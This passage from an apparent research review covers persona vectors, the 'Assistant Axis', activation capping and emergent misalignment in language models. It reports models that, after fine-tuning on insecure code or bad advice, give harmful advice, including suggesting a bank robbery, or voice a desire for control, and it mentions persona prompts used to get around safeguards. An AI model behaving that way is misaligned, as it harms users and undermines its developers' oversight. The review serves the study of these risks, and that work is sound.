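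v = (average activations when the trait is present) − (average activations when it is absent).

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applied this method to 53 traits in two small open models. A language model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies expressed each trait. At the highest steering strength, scores for general traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm rose by an average of 21 points in Qwen3-8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. Scores for the nine agentic traits rose by only 4 and 2 points, respectively.

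This could mean that training has fixed the agentic traits firmly, or that the scores had less room to rise, since both models already scored at least 70 on all nine. The researchers did not systematically steer in the opposite direction. *PERSONA* (2026) found a similar limit. Steering raised most questionnaire scores steadily, but the effect of the "dependable" vector levelled off, perhaps because the model was already highly conscientious. The agentic scores also came from single questions, such as how the model would proceed after a teammate had stopped because of ambiguous instructions. A model can give a resourceful answer to such a question but still give up during the actual task.

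Persona vectors can also be used to measure traits. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), projections onto these vectors rose with the trait level specified in the system prompt. A developer could use this to check whether a prompt has changed the model's activations, but it doesn't establish that the model will behave as prompted throughout a long task.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* looks for a direction that represents the default persona as a whole. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. This axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most, and that direction is very similar in all three models. When the researchers compared traits instead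 of roles, "conscientious" and "methodical" were at the Assistant's end and "flippant" was at the other.

Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. Told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally described itself as a language model, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards. A gentler method, activation capping, acts only when the projection falls below a chosen minimum τ:

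h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the list of activations and v the axis. In the two-number example, a minimum of 12 would raise the projection from 11 to 12, while a projection of 13 would stay as it is. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

The axis also predicts behaviour to some extent. The researchers opened conversations in 2,750 ways, measured the model's position on the axis, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The model tended to give more harmful replies when it was further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Each opening's rate of harmful replies is an average over 440 requests, so chance explains little of the remaining variation. Much of it depends on which other character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but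 the demon gives more harmful replies.

A model's position on the axis depends heavily on the situation. The user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell. Models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, and drifted away when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The weights may therefore hold something like an if-then profile, in which certain messages bring out the Assistant and others weaken it. Technical requests kept the models in character, which is encouraging for users of coding agents, but these conversations lasted at most 15 turns and nobody measured how carefully the models worked.

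### What happens when training changes one habit

If several habits share an internal cause, training that changes one should change the others. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it also began to behave badly when answering unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features. Each feature has its own direction,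 and only a few are active at a time.

One feature, the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the behavioural test found no misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. Tracking this internal cause let the researchers detect a risk before it showed in behaviour, although they had the advantage of knowing what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

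*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in four smaller open models. The models gave misaligned answers 16.7% to 35.0% of the time after training on subtly harmful advice, but in at most one answer out of 240 after training on good advice in the same fields. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misalignment in 62% of answers without any harmful training. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the misalignment isn't just a result of disturbing the model. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant could induce misalignment, and the ones that induced it best were not always the ones that could remove it, so it may have several causes.

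The size of the effect varies between models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to open questions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
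| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

In the two Qwen models, part of the drop also occurred with secure code, so it can't all be due to the harmful content. Many other open models hardly react to insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports results for 11 open models, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both of two training runs. Llama 3.1 8B didn't in either run, but when Vetter and colleagues trained it on harmful advice, 23% to 27% of its answers were misaligned. A model's susceptibility therefore depends on the training data, so a ranking based on one dataset may not hold for another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) averaged results over 13 datasets and found that the two newest of its eight models were the least susceptible, though newer models were not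 consistently less susceptible than older ones. All eight also became less coherent, so some of their bad answers may reflect damage to their abilities.

### What emergent misalignment implies about traits

The spread from code to unrelated questions is good evidence that some habits share a cause, but weaker evidence of a uniform character, because most of the smaller models' answers remained acceptable even after harmful training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, and reports that a model's activations before the training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. Wang and colleagues also found that the pattern of misbehaviour varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely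 to give users harmful advice.

The new disposition was also easy to remove. In GPT-4o, 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A disposition can therefore appear in many situations and still be removed by a little more training. Working habits may be harder to change, since light training on Claude Opus 5's trajectories barely changed how a Gemma model worked in the *AGENTHABIT* study. How widely a disposition applies matters more to a customer in daily use, but its resistance to training matters when the developer updates the model.

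Researchers disagree about why harmful training changes these habits together. Wang and colleagues suggest, in line with the persona selection model, that the habits belong to one character, a malicious one that the training strengthens. Costa and Vicente propose that the training also causes "persona-model collapse", which is damage to the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. On this view, some of the bad behaviour comes from a character breaking down rather than from a new one taking its place.

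They tested this by having models play 100 characters and answer each question ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o's answers to the same question, in the same character, differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure-code training and none before retraining. But their overall measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure-code training and 60% after secure-code training, so much of the loss comes from retraining in general. The steering experiments give stronger support to the malicious-character explanation, though both processes could occur together.

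Other work that Costa and Vicente cite suggests that a model may learn to be broadly misaligned more easily than it learns to misbehave in one narrow field. If this is the main reason misbehaviour spreads, the spread is better evidence of what models learn easily than of how the model's character worked beforehand.

### One representation per trait, or one per situation?

A direction found by averaging over many situations can hide differences between them. *From Representations to Behaviors* reduced this problem by comparing opposite reactions to the same situation. For each Big Five trait, the researchers collected 500 pairs of descriptions, one showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level. They used the pairs to find candidate features in a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then chose one feature per trait by testing the effects of steering. The chosen features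 still distinguished high from low levels after the researchers reworded the descriptions.

Next, they steered the model while it gave advice in a separate set of everyday situations. The table shows how often it chose advice that reflected a high level of the trait.

| Trait | Feature weakened | No steering | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
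| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, though openness barely changed, and the total range for conscientiousness was under eight percentage points. A vector made by simple averaging did worse, making conscientious advice less common whether the researchers added or subtracted it. A direction therefore may not control the trait it is named after.

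One feature can therefore influence a trait across many situations. But these are averages, so a rise from 44.6% to 66.1% could come from a moderate change in every situation or a large change in half of them. The selection rule was also lenient, since a feature needed to produce a clear change on only one test question.

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found more variation between situations. They sorted questions into 30 topics and had models answer them with high and low levels of each Big Five trait. For each topic, they identified the neurons (single units within a layer) whose activity differed most between high and low levels of a trait. These neurons varied with the topic. On a map of the activity patterns, the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as different traits were. Related topics lay close together, and different questions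 on the same topic produced similar patterns, much as an if-then profile would predict.

Some of this variation may reflect the subject matter, because the map used the neurons' total activity, and a question about fashion will activate different neurons from one about philosophy whatever the model's personality. Steering is a better test. Wei and colleagues compared their method, which chooses neurons to suit the topic, with an earlier one that uses the same neurons for every topic. The topic-specific method averaged 9.59 out of 10 on one benchmark and 9.26 on another, while the general method averaged 9.43 and 9.09. For conscientiousness, the general method did slightly better on the first benchmark. If each situation had an entirely separate representation, the general method should have scored much lower.

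The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. *From Representations to Behaviors* found one usable feature per trait, while Wei and colleagues found different neurons for different topics. A feature is a pattern across many neurons, and parts of it could be more active in some situations than in others. Both studies tested small models on short questions, so neither shows whether the pattern would last through a long task.

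### Is there a direction for persistence?

Most research on internal causes concerns tone, honesty or harmfulness. Work on persistence, effort or early stopping in agents appears scarce, and the most direct attempt to steer persistence failed.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for directions for five agentic traits in one Qwen model and tested them in 50 short scenarios. Steering toward autonomy reduced the average number of times the agent asked the user for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per run, and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Steering toward persistence had no clear effect at the lowest strength, and at twice that strength the agents took fewer turns instead of more.

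Yap concludes that all five directions mainly affect a single tendency to act instead of asking. But the study counted a run as autonomous whenever the agent asked no questions, even if it did nothing else. The persistence direction suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, so it may only have made the agent less active. The scenarios also lasted at most five turns, too few to test whether an agent keeps going after repeated setbacks.

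In the study, a direction for eagerness to use tools and a direction for willingness to take risks predicted almost equally well whether a prompt called for a high or low level of the trait. Steering with the tool-use direction changed what the agent did, but steering with the risk direction only made the agent less active, which suggests that the risk direction predicted the trait without causing it. Similarly, the maps that probes recovered from a model crossing a grid may not affect how the model moves.

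Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) report a more promising result in *The Value Axis*, which tests whether Qwen3-8B represents how well its current approach is going. They built 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns after each attempt whether it succeeded. In the first paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the word or mark that satisfied the rule from the average activations after it.

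The resulting direction also worked in mathematics and programming. The projection was usually higher for correct code than for faulty code, and it dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach to a mathematics problem. Steering upward made the model keep to its approach and write code with fewer comments, while steering downward made it backtrack more often.

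This direction may influence when a model decides that its work is good enough, which matters for both persistence and diligence. But a model can give up an approach without giving up the task. An agent that abandons a failing repair and tries another is still persistent, and one that is too sure of its first repair may stop without checking it. The projection also rises and falls within a single answer, so it describes a passing state. A trait would be a lasting difference between models in how low the projection must fall before they change course or give up, and Jiang and colleagues measured only one model. *The Halt Vector* (2026) uses steering to make models reason more efficiently, but deciding when to stop thinking about an answer is different from deciding when to abandon a task.

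Comparing models this way would be difficult because each has its own activations, so a projection of 11 in one does not mean the same as 11 in another. Starting with two versions of one model would be easier, such as the web agent that stopped too soon and its retrained version, which hardly ever stopped. Comparing their activations just before the original agent stops could reveal a direction for stopping. Steering both versions along it on tasks unlike those in their training would show how broadly it affects their behavior.
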